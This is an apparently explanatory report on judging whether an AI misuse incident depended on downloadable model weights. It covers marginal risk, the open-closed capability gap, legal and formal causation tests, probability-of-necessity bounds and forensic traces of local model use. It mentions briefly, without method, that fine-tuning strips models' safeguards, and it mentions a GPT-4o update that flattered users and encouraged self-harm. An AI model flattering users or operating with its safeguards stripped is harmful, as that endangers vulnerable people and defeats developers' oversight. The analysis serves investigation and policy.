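# Establishing whether an AI misuse incident required downloadable model weights

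## Model weights, API access and the question investigators face

Misusing an AI model means using it to do harm on purpose, such as breaking into a company's network or making sexual images of someone without their consent. After such an incident, investigators may have to work out whether the harm depended on the model's weights being downloadable. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model, while others keep them private and let people use the model only on a company's servers. If access through a company's servers would have worked just as well for the wrongdoer, publishing the weights made little difference to that incident.

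### What the user holds and what the provider holds

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not a given user did so. The term is narrower than "open source", since most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A closed model's weights stay with the developer. People use it through API access, also called hosted access, which means using a model that runs on someone else's servers, through a programming interface or an app.

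With hosted access, every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, screen it, refuse it and close the account it came from. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute note in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, automatic screening and user bans all require control over access to the model. Withdrawing a model also requires that control. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A site that distributes weights can take them down, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues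 (2026) think in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights keep their copies.

Whoever holds the weights can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Fine-tuning can produce a stripped model, which is an open-weight model that rarely or never refuses a request. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. A capable team can make a stripped model and share it, so the person who misuses it need not have the skill to make one. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections that way. Removing protections is far cheaper with public weights, and nobody can undo it.

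A model with downloadable weights may run on a computer other than the actor's own. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list three places where an open-weight model may run: on local machines, on a general cloud service, or with a company that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer sees none of this use. However, a specialist host knows which model it is serving and could cooperate with the developer. The table adds the routes that do not involve a download.

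| Access route | Who holds the logs | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy on the actor's own hardware | The actor, if anyone | Nobody |
| Downloaded copy on a rented cloud machine | The actor has the requests; the cloud company has account and billing records | The cloud company, though the actor can move the copy elsewhere |
| API of another company that hosts the model | The host | The host |
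| The developer's own API | The developer | The developer |
| Reseller of API access | The reseller knows the customer; the provider sees the reseller's account | Either of them |
| Stolen account | The provider, under the owner's name | The provider or the owner |

An API ban is less effective when the model is open-weight. Anthropic can cut off a user's access to Claude, at least under that account, but a user whom the Chinese company Moonshot AI bans from its Kimi API can still download Kimi.

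### Using an open-weight model is not the same as needing its weights

News reports and incident summaries often identify the model an attacker used but go no further. Knowing that the attacker used an open-weight model does not establish that the attacker needed the weights. That claim is about what would have happened without them, so it requires much more evidence, and investigators first have to agree on what "needed" means.

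An incident involving an open-weight model may not have involved downloaded weights, because developers of such models usually sell API access as well, sometimes before they release the weights. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October 2026 that Moonshot had put the model on its API that day and promised the weights by 4 November. Anyone who misused Kimi K3.1 Pro in the last week of October therefore did so through a server, but a database entry written a month later would still list the model as open-weight. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in a similar order. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, the company gave access first to vetted security partners and then to API customers, and released the weights to the public last.

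An actor may also choose an open-weight model for its price or its weak safeguards and never download it. At the developers' own advertised rates, AISI put the cost of a long simulated network attack at roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. An actor who rents the model gets that saving. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a model refuses that little as released, an actor may not need to remove its safeguards, and a hosted version would do unless the host had added filters. A transcript full of compliant answers is thus poor evidence that anybody altered the model.

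Unlike access through a server, having the weights lets a user change the model at will and run it without a provider who can see the requests or close the account. A claim that an actor needed the weights generally has to depend on one of these differences.

### Marginal risk

Researchers and governments have mostly studied the general question of marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond closed models and existing technology. Later work draws on a six-step framework that Kapoor and colleagues adapted from threat modelling in computer security and published in February 2024.

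1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that someone is and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, over and above what the two previous steps turned up.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, including with AI.
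6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The search for evidence of marginal risk is the part closest to an investigator's work, because the analyst has to choose a baseline, either the world as it stands or one in which the developer had offered the model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warn that anyone who chooses the API baseline must check how well API safeguards work in practice rather than assume that a closed release is safer.

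They applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for the job, defenders could use the same models, and a closed provider would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security engineer's. They judged the marginal risk considerable for altered sexual images of real people. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, which older tools did not offer, and could run the models on a phone or laptop. A closed provider could enforce rules against such images, but users of an open model could easily get round them, so the developer's loss of control mattered far more here than in the search for software flaws.

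Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot by itself show that open weights raised the risk.

Later in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted a stricter version of the idea in a report the White House had ordered. To count as marginal, a risk had to exceed each of the risks from comparable closed models, from other technology and lesser AI models, and from weights already in circulation. By this standard, releasing a model adds little marginal risk if many people have already downloaded a similar one, even if both are dangerous. NTIA said explicitly that this did not make it wise to release an unsafe model.

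Nobody has a good estimate of the marginal risk from releasing model weights. Bengio and colleagues call estimating it complex and dependent on context, and add that assessing each release separately misses how small increases that each look acceptable can compound into a large one. Casper and colleagues, writing in August 2026, attribute much of the uncertainty to the open-weight ecosystem, where use is so scattered that researchers struggle to track a model's spread or its effects. Testing before release has not resolved the uncertainty either. Of the frontier open-weight models Casper and colleagues examined, they knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of fine-tuning it for harmful purposes in pre-release tests. Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with closed models and existing tools, more than two years after Kapoor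 and colleagues asked for one.

The low rating for software flaws also needs redoing, since it dates from early 2024. By October 2026, researchers could use GLM-5.3 to turn published but not yet distributed Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. People disagree about whether such abilities have led to much extra harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's hacking-capable Claude Mythos had leaked in the spring, because GLM-5.3 had since reached that level and little had visibly changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument, but nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right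 word. Lambert's point that an exploit is only one step, because the attacker still has to get a victim to the malicious website, is relevant to any incident.

Marginal risk is measured across society as a whole, so even a good estimate would not establish whether a particular incident required downloadable weights. Open weights may add almost nothing to the overall risk of one kind of harm, yet an actor banned by every provider may have needed a local copy to cause it. The added risk is considerable for abusive images, but an actor may have made them on a website that did not vet its users or their requests.

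### The capability gap

The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones limits what an investigator can plausibly claim. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures exclude models that laboratories have but do not sell. In a May 2026 analysis using its own index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

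The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, using different tests and slightly older models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Estimates of up to a year still circulate, including in some 2026 publications, but they are based on older models.

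Closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, so an actor seldom needs downloadable weights for capability alone. In general terms, Claude Fable 5.1 has offered paying customers since the start of September whatever Kimi K3.1 Pro could do in December. But a customer would have had to get past Anthropic's refusals and monitoring, so the argument about whether a particular incident required downloadable weights usually has to focus on those safeguards. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as a few months for defenders to prepare, while a dangerous ability exists only behind safeguards.

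An investigator has to compare the model the actor used with the alternatives available that week, since using today's models would make the alternatives look more capable than they were. The comparison also depends on the kind of task. A model three months behind on a general index may be seven months behind at hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

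### Who needs an answer

Courts are one audience for an investigation's findings. If a victim sues the developer of an open-weight model, the court will want to know whether publishing the weights contributed to the harm or whether the actor just happened to use that model. The law so far gives little guidance on altered models. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible when a modified open-weight model causes harm, and Casper and colleagues add that such a model has often passed between many parties in several jurisdictions. If investigators find that the actor used the model through a hosting service, the host and its logs would become part of the case.

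Regulators deciding whether to restrict the publication of weights treat a single incident as evidence about a rule that would cover every release. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and advised the government to build up its capacity to monitor. In 2026 Washington "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects governments to do little until the first serious harm and then to ban open weights in a panic. If he is right, policy will depend heavily on how people interpret that incident. Proof that the culprit had rented the model from a careless host would support rules on hosts. It would only weakly support a ban on downloads, unless the host could offer the model only because the weights were public.

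Developers must decide whether to release a model's weights before any harm has occurred, and they cannot undo a release. Tse and colleagues advise them to base their precautions on how the model compares with the best closed models, with the heaviest testing for a model that would exceed them and lighter measures for one well below. They also describe several options between publishing and withholding the weights, such as offering the model by API while deciding whether to release them. Past incidents can inform that decision. If the people who did harm needed only hosted access, a developer gains little safety by withholding the weights while selling access to anyone, and would do better to screen its customers. If they relied on copies with the safeguards removed, delaying release and developing safeguards that survive fine-tuning would both postpone similar misuse.

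## Defining the claim: necessary for what, and compared with what

The claim that an incident required downloadable weights means that it would have turned out differently without them. Investigators can check this only after they specify which outcome would have been different and what the actor would have had instead of the weights. Lawyers usually assess claims of this kind with the but-for test, which asks whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

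### The but-for test

To apply the test, an investigator has to judge what would have happened if the facts had been different. The encyclopedia gives the example of a sailor who falls off a tug and drowns after somebody has destroyed the life preserver. Nobody can be sure that a crewmate would have thought of the life preserver and thrown it far enough in time. The same difficulty arises with an actor who used a local copy of a model. If a hosted model had refused the request, the actor might have reworded it, opened an account elsewhere, hired someone or given up.

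The answer also depends on what the investigator imagines in place of the condition removed. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe, 2016) gives the example of a driver going ten miles an hour over the limit, who might otherwise have driven a little slower or might have been playing golf. According to the paper, lawyers in practice remove only the condition at issue and leave everything else as it was. For this claim, the condition is that people could download the weights. Removing it leaves the model in place, with all its abilities and any API its developer sells. An investigator who removes the whole model is instead studying whether the incident required AI.

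The but-for test is also easy to pass. In the encyclopedia's example, oxygen in the air over England and timber in Scotland were probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. An attacker's electricity supply passes the test as well. The law therefore adds further limits on responsibility. Anglo-American courts generally treat a responsible adult's later act of deliberate, voluntary harm as breaking the causal chain from earlier conduct. A developer may therefore not be liable for a crime even if it could not have happened without the weights the developer published.

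### Harm, scale, speed and concealment

In an invented case, an extortionist steals the records of 4,000 patients from a clinic and downloads a copy of Heron, an open-weight model, with its safeguards removed. The extortionist runs the model at home to read the records and write each patient a threatening letter, and sends all the letters within two days. Police take three months to find a suspect. With hosted access alone, the extortionist would have sent 300 letters over two weeks because providers would have kept closing the accounts, and the providers' logs would have led police to a suspect within days.

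| Outcome | With the local copy | With hosted access only | Was the local copy necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any extortion at all | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scale | 4,000 letters | 300 letters | Yes, for the other 3,700 |
| Speed | Two days | Two weeks | Yes |
| Concealment | Three months | A few days | Yes |

Both sides in an argument about open weights could cite this case accurately. One side could say that the extortion would have happened anyway, and the other could say that thousands of people received threats because the weights were public.

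Almost anything becomes necessary if the outcome is described in enough detail. If the outcome is "these 4,000 letters, word for word", the extortionist needed Heron, because no other model would have written those exact letters. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, recommends asking whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did. The encyclopedia objects that by this method everything causes everything else. Wright and Puppe observe that one could prove a hat contributed to an injury by describing the victim as the injured person wearing a hat. In their view, the legal injury usually excludes its exact time and place, which serve only to identify the event.

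Investigators of AI misuse should be a little less strict about what they include in the description of the harm, because scale, speed and concealment can be harms in themselves. But they should have a reason for including each one, and settle on it before they know the answer. Scale belongs in the description because every additional patient is another victim. Speed belongs there if someone could have used the extra time a slower attack would have allowed, for instance if the clinic would have warned its patients in the second week. Courts count an act as a cause when it makes a harm happen sooner, so a local copy of the model that saved the extortionist one afternoon would strictly qualify, but regulators should disregard so small a difference. Concealment matters mostly because of the further harm the actor does while still free, since the letters have already arrived by the time the police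 start looking.

### Three counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a stated alternative to what happened. People who argue about open weights tend to use three of them without saying which.

- No local copy. This actor has no copy of the weights. Everyone else still does, including companies that host the model.
- No release. The developer never published this model's weights but sells API access to it. Other open-weight models exist as before.
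- No open-weight equivalent. No developer has published the weights of any model of similar ability. The models exist, but people can reach them only through their developers' services, and older and weaker open-weight models remain in circulation.

Each comparison suits a different decision. A rule that stops suspicious customers from downloading weights would at best leave this actor without a local copy. A developer deciding whether to publish one model should compare the incident with a world without that release. Only a general restriction on open weights, applied early enough and in every country with a capable laboratory, would prevent any open-weight equivalent from existing. Evidence that supports one of these policies is therefore often poor evidence for another.

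All three need more detail. "Similar ability" has to mean similar ability at the specific task, not a similar score on a general index. The investigator should also say whether "no release" rules out a leak or a release limited to approved users. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 to show that developers have trouble enforcing limits on who may hold a model's weights, and they add that users can pass copies to each other directly. A restricted release might therefore have left the extortionist in much the same position as a public one.

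### The same crime by three routes

In the case already described, the extortionist ran a local copy of stripped Heron. If a website at the time would have served the same model to anyone with a payment card, the extortionist could have rented it and written all 4,000 letters, and the local copy was only a convenience. If Heron's developer had never released the weights, no website would have offered stripped Heron, but another open-weight model might have written letters just as frightening. If there had been no open-weight equivalent either, the extortionist would have had to use a closed model with safeguards, use a weaker model, or write the letters by hand. The claim that the crime needed open weights is most likely to hold in this last comparison, but even there it fails if a closed model would have written the letters.

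Now suppose the extortionist never downloaded anything and wrote the letters through the developer's own API, whose filters did not flag them. Removing the local copy changes nothing, because there was none. If the developer had withheld the weights but sold the same API with the same filters, the extortionist could still have written the letters. The same holds if no developer had published comparable weights. Downloadable weights were therefore not necessary for the crime on any of the three comparisons, even though Heron is listed as an open-weight model in every database. The developer might have filtered more carefully had it kept the weights, since it has little reason to police its API when banned customers can download the model. That is a claim about the developer's conduct and needs its own evidence.

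In a further version, the extortionist pays a website that runs a copy of Heron, with its safeguards removed, on its own servers. The extortionist doesn't need a local copy, but the website's operators need the weights to alter the model and offer it beyond the developer's control. If Heron's developer had withheld the weights, the operators would have had to remove the safeguards from another open-weight model. If there had been no comparable one, they could only have resold access to a closed model, whose developer might have cut them off.

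| Route | Extortionist has no local copy | Heron's weights never released | No open-weight equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Crime goes ahead if a host would have served it | Goes ahead if another open-weight model would have done | Goes ahead if a closed or weaker model would have done |
| Developer's own API | Goes ahead unchanged | Goes ahead if the API and its filters stay the same | Goes ahead if the API and its filters stay the same |
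| Website serving a stripped copy | Goes ahead unchanged | Goes ahead if the website could strip another model | Goes ahead if a closed or weaker model would have done |

A finding has to name who needed the weights. In the website case, it can be true both that the attacker did not need downloadable weights and that the attack depended on them. Reporting only the first makes the release look irrelevant, while reporting only the second suggests that the attacker had the skill and hardware to run a model. A more complete claim is that the website's operators needed Heron's weights to offer the service through which the extortionist reached 4,000 patients, compared with a world in which Heron's developer had sold only API access.

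### When two models would each have sufficed

Suppose the extortionist had two models ready, the local copy of Heron and an account with a careless host that served another open-weight model. Either could have written all the letters, but the extortionist used only the local copy. Without the local copy, the extortionist would have used the account to write the letters, so the copy fails the but-for test. The account also fails, since the copy would have written the letters without it. On a literal reading of the test, neither model was a cause of the letters, even though the local copy wrote them.

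In pre-emption, one sufficient cause acts before another can. The standard legal example is a fire that burns down a house shortly before a second fire reaches it. In overdetermination, both causes act together, as when two fires merge and each would have destroyed the house alone. (Some writers use "overdetermination" for both.) Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause in either situation, and courts reject that conclusion. Wright and Puppe insist that such situations are not rare in law. They are probably common in AI misuse, where an actor can keep accounts with several providers and a few downloaded models at little cost.

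Hart and Honoré, two legal philosophers, sketched a reply that Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed into the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the outcome, and that would not have been sufficient without it. The stolen records, the local copy and the extortionist's decision to run it were together sufficient to produce the extortion letters. The records and the decision would not have been sufficient without the copy, so the copy was a cause. A sufficient set that needed the hosted account would also have to include the extortionist sending the records to it. That never happened, so the account was not a cause.

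In a variant of this story, the extortionist gives each model the whole job and sends every patient two letters, one from each model. Either letter alone would have frightened the patient into paying. Each model is then a necessary element of its own sufficient set, so both are causes of the payments under the NESS test.

The weak point is the word "sufficient". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright answers that the poison's set is not sufficient because it lacks the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that poisoning and drinking were enough for death either way, and asks where the list of further conditions would stop, since it would also have to include that Pamela had no natural immunity and that nobody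 gave her an antidote. Likewise, a set for the local copy would have to include that the computer did not break down and that the postal service was not on strike.

Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl, who works on the mathematics of causation, avoid the problem by writing the situation down as equations. The analyst lists the relevant facts as variables and states how each depends on the others. For the extortionist with an idle account, three equations are enough:

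- The copy writes the letters if the extortionist has the copy.
- The account writes the letters if the extortionist has the account and the copy does not write them.
- The patients receive letters if the copy or the account writes them.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines a cause of an outcome by three conditions. First, both the cause and the outcome actually occurred. Second, changing the cause makes the outcome disappear when some set of other variables, possibly none, is held at its actual values. Third, the cause includes no unnecessary parts. In the extortion case, the account wrote nothing. If that fact is held fixed and the copy is removed, no patient receives a letter, so having the copy was a cause. The account fails the second condition because the copy writes the letters whether or not the account exists.

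When both models write a full set of letters, removing either one leaves the patients just as frightened. Only removing both changes the outcome. Under the 2015 definition, the pair is the cause, and each model is part of a cause. Under the earlier version, which Halpern described in 2014, each model is a cause by itself, but with a reduced degree of responsibility. This degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that model. With two sufficient models, N is 1 and each has responsibility 1/2; with five, each has 1/5. If the two models had instead written 2,000 letters each, the total of 4,000 would depend on both, and each would have full responsibility for it.

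The verdict depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern shows this with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the equations include only who threw, the two throws look alike. The analyst has to add whose rock hit the bottle to identify Suzy's throw, and not Billy's, as the cause. In a misuse case, a list of the models on the actor's computer is like the record of who threw. The investigator also needs to know which model produced the output used in the incident.

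Specialists have not settled on a definition of causation, and Halpern says he knows no convincing way to argue that any one is right. The rival definitions are more similar than they look, though. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern wrote a formal version of the NESS test that agreed with the Halpern–Pearl account on every example in the paper that introduced it. Beckers's *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) combines the NESS test with a condition that the cause made a difference, weakened to handle pre-emption. Recent work still builds on the 2015 definition, including *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses pre-emption and overdetermination as its two main test patterns.

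Investigators can use these accounts to identify what produced the harm, but not to show that the harm required it. The extortionist with an idle account did not need the local copy, even though he used it to write every letter, and here the simple but-for test gives the right answer. Courts may want to know both what produced the harm and whether it was necessary. Wright and Puppe separate the two, treating the likelihood that a victim would have been no better off anyway as a possible limit on responsibility rather than a denial of causation.

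Halpern's idea that a pair can be the cause is still useful for policy. Both of the extortionist's models had public weights. Removing only one would have changed nothing, but in a world with no open-weight equivalent, both would have been unavailable and the extortion might well have failed. If the idle account had instead been with a closed model whose safeguards would not have stopped the letters, removing every open-weight model would have made no difference.

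### The probability of necessity

Investigators can rarely be certain what an actor would have done, so they may have to give necessity as a probability. The probability of necessity, or PN, is the probability that an outcome which followed a factor would not have occurred without it. For an actor who had the weights and succeeded:

PN = P(the actor would have failed with API access only, given that the actor had the weights and succeeded)

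Nobody observes the same actor both with and without the weights, so PN does not follow directly from success rates. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far such rates narrow it down. Write p₁ for the share of actors who succeed with the weights and p₀ for the share who succeed with API access only. If there is no confounding, meaning that the two groups would have succeeded equally often under the same conditions, then

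(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

with zero as the lower limit whenever p₀ is larger than p₁. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can tighten these bounds without assuming more.

Suppose 12 of 100 actors succeed with the weights, and 9 of the same 100 would have succeeded with API access. These success rates are consistent with different values of PN. If all 9 are among the 12, only 3 of the 12 needed the weights, and PN is 3/12, or 0.25. But the 9 might be entirely different people, who do well with a polished hosted service but could never have got a local copy running. In that case, all 12 needed the weights, and PN is 1.

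Monotonicity rules out the second situation. It is the assumption that nobody who fails with the weights would have succeeded with API access. Under both assumptions, PN equals the lower bound, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk (the ratio of the two success rates).

| Success with weights | Success with API access | RR | PN with both assumptions | Range without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
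| 12% | 9% | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 12% | 3% | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |

The upper bound falls below 1 only when the two success rates add up to more than 100%. If 80% succeeded with the weights and 60% with API access, PN would lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Attempts at serious misuse presumably fail far more often than that, so in practice success rates give a lower bound but no useful upper bound. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how an analyst who knows part of the causal structure can tighten the bounds.

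Monotonicity is a doubtful assumption here. Closed models are more capable, and an API spares its user the work of running a model, so some actors would surely do better with hosted access. It is therefore safer to treat 0.25 and 0.75 as minimums. The figures also depend on the counterfactual. The rate could realistically be 9% if "API access" includes websites that serve models with their safeguards removed, but it could be 3% if the term covers only the guarded services of closed developers. Two analysts who agree on every fact could therefore report different figures, one 0.25 and the other 0.75, because they define "API access" differently.

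PN can be high even when the weights rarely help. Tian and Pearl also define the probability of sufficiency, the chance that someone who failed without the factor would have succeeded with it. Under both assumptions, with success rates of 12% with the weights and 3% through an API, it is 0.09/0.97, or about 0.09. Someone who succeeded with the weights probably needed them, but more than nine in ten of those who failed through an API would have failed with the weights too. Investigators looking back at an incident need PN, while a developer deciding whether to release a model would learn more from the probability of sufficiency.

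Confounding can distort the result in either direction. Suppose half of all actors use local copies and 12% of them succeed, while 3% of the API users succeed. The simple formula gives a PN of 0.75. But people who can run a stripped model at home may be more skilled to begin with. Suppose an experiment showed that 6% of all actors would succeed if everyone had only API access. Since API users are half the group and succeed 3% of the time, local-copy users would have to succeed 9% of the time through an API to bring the average to 6%. Under monotonicity, their PN is then 0.25, and skill would explain most of the apparent effect of the weights.

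Tian and Pearl give a general formula for such situations, which needs no assumption about confounding or monotonicity. The lower bound is

[P(success) − P(success if everyone had API access only)] / P(had the weights and succeeded)

and the upper bound is

[P(failure if everyone had API access only) − P(had API access only and failed)] / P(had the weights and succeeded)

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. It requires both an experiment and records of what people did when they chose for themselves. If the investigator cannot rule out confounding, either kind of data alone leaves PN anywhere between 0 and 1.

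In Tian and Pearl's invented drug example, the simple formula understates the probability of necessity (PN). In the trial, 16 patients in 1,000 die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a PN of only 0.125. Among patients who choose for themselves, half take the drug, and it looks protective because only 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. But the non-users' deaths come to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is the total the trial predicts if nobody takes the drug. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN is 1 for those who took it and died. Tian and Pearl concede that they contrived the numbers, but trials of AI assistance have the same limitation. Those trials could supply success rates for volunteers, who are not the people who go looking for a stripped model.

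### The doubling-of-risk rule

Courts have used a version of this calculation in civil cases about toxic injury. Suppose a claimant was exposed to a chemical and has a disease that unexposed people also get, and no medical test can distinguish their cases from the claimant's. The claimant usually has to show that the chemical more likely than not caused the disease. Many courts have accepted evidence that exposure more than doubles the risk as enough to show this, since 1 − 1/RR exceeds 0.5 when the relative risk (RR) exceeds 2. By this rule, a 12% success rate with the weights against 3% through an API would be enough to attribute the incident to the weights, but 12% against 9% would not.

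Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that PN exceeds one half, but PN can also exceed one half when the relative risk is below 2, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound. At 12% against 9%, PN could be anything from 0.25 to 1, so a court that dismissed the claim would be treating the lowest possible value as the best estimate.

The more basic objection is that the figure describes a group. With success rates of 12% and 3%, the formula assigns 0.75 to every successful actor who had the weights, including one who downloaded a model and then did all the work through a hosted account. Wright and Puppe argue that a standard of proof should require the court to form a belief about what happened in the particular case, rather than settle for a statistical probability. When nobody can find out what happened, they think courts should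 say so and decide openly who should bear the loss. Some courts already make defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the injury. The objection is stronger for AI misuse than for many diseases, because investigators can often learn how an actor worked from a seized computer or a provider's logs, while a tumour may carry no trace of its cause. An investigator who has such evidence should judge the case on it.

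Climate scientists use the same quantity to attribute extreme weather. They run climate models with and without human greenhouse gas emissions and count how often a heatwave of a given severity occurs in each set of runs. They then divide the frequency without emissions by the frequency with them and subtract the result from one. Hannart and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events*, showed that this fraction is the probability of necessity under the assumptions of no confounding and monotonicity. They also recommended reporting sufficiency alongside it. Climate scientists can set the emissions in each simulation, which removes confounding from the comparison, but the result then depends on the accuracy of the climate model. They also have to define the event broadly enough to count it, because a heatwave defined by its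 exact temperatures on exact dates would almost never recur in either set of runs.

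## Finding out which model was used and how it was reached

Before asking whether an actor needed downloadable weights, an investigator has to find out which model the actor used and how they reached it. One piece of evidence rarely establishes both. A model file on a laptop can identify a model exactly, but the laptop's owner may have done the harmful work on a website. A payment to a hosting company shows that someone rented a model, or at least a computer, but not which model they ran.

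### Seized devices

Many people who run language models at home use Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp, which are all free. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed each program on clean Windows and Linux machines, entered ten scripted prompts, shut the machines down and searched the disks.

| Program | Traces of the model | Prompts recovered from the disk |
|---|---|---|
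| LM Studio | Weight files in folders named after the publisher and release | All, with the replies |
| Ollama | A list of the files that make up each model, with their hashes | All those typed into Ollama itself, without replies; its history file omits requests from other software |
| llama.cpp | Weight files wherever the user put them | Those included in the launch command; none typed during a session |

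A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If a weight file on the disk has the same hash as a published release, the two files are identical for practical purposes, and the investigator knows exactly which model it is. Changing even one weight produces an unrelated hash, so a stripped or compressed copy matches only if somebody has published that same copy. When nothing matches, the weight file's header usually lists the model's architecture, size and degree of compression, though the file's owner could have edited the header.

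Murtuza found that LM Studio can leave behind the folders that describe a model after the user has deleted its weights. The folder names show where the file came from on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, even if the user renamed the file.

To show that the extortionist in the clinic case used a model on the disk, police would want a saved conversation that contains the patients' letters and identifies the model that wrote them. LM Studio stores such conversations with their times and keeps a separate history of requests from scripts. llama.cpp keeps the prompts from an interactive session only in the computer's memory, so officers lose them if they switch the machine off before copying the memory. Murtuza suggests that choosing a program that leaves so few traces may point to a sophisticated suspect, but this is weak evidence because many hobbyists also use llama.cpp. The recovery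 rates also depend on the suspect not having encrypted the disk or run everything from a removable drive.

The hardware limits which models could have run on a machine. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) report in *Ransomware 3.0* that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b takes up about 14 GB and gpt-oss-120b about 65 GB. They ran the models on a machine with two 45 GB graphics cards. An ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory could not have run the larger model at any useful speed. The limit is approximate, because compression shrinks a model and llama.cpp can split the work between the graphics card and the main processor. The presence of a powerful graphics card proves even less about whether a model ran on the machine, since people also buy these cards for games.

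A seized computer can also contain evidence of hosted use. Many people now use models through an agent, a program that lets a model carry out tasks with a computer's tools. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, installed a popular open-source agent called OpenClaw and compared the disk before and after each action. OpenClaw's files record the provider and model version, and its transcripts show when a user switched models. The files also contain API keys, which a provider can match to an account. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, but OpenClaw deletes runtime logs that are more than 24 hours old, usually the next time it starts. If a log lists an action that is missing from the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

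Such files show which model the user selected and where the agent sent its requests. If the address belongs to the model's developer, that is good evidence of which model was used and how it was reached. If it belongs to a reseller, the model's name is only the reseller's claim, and the reseller could secretly pass the requests to a cheaper model.

### An exposed server: the Unit 42 case

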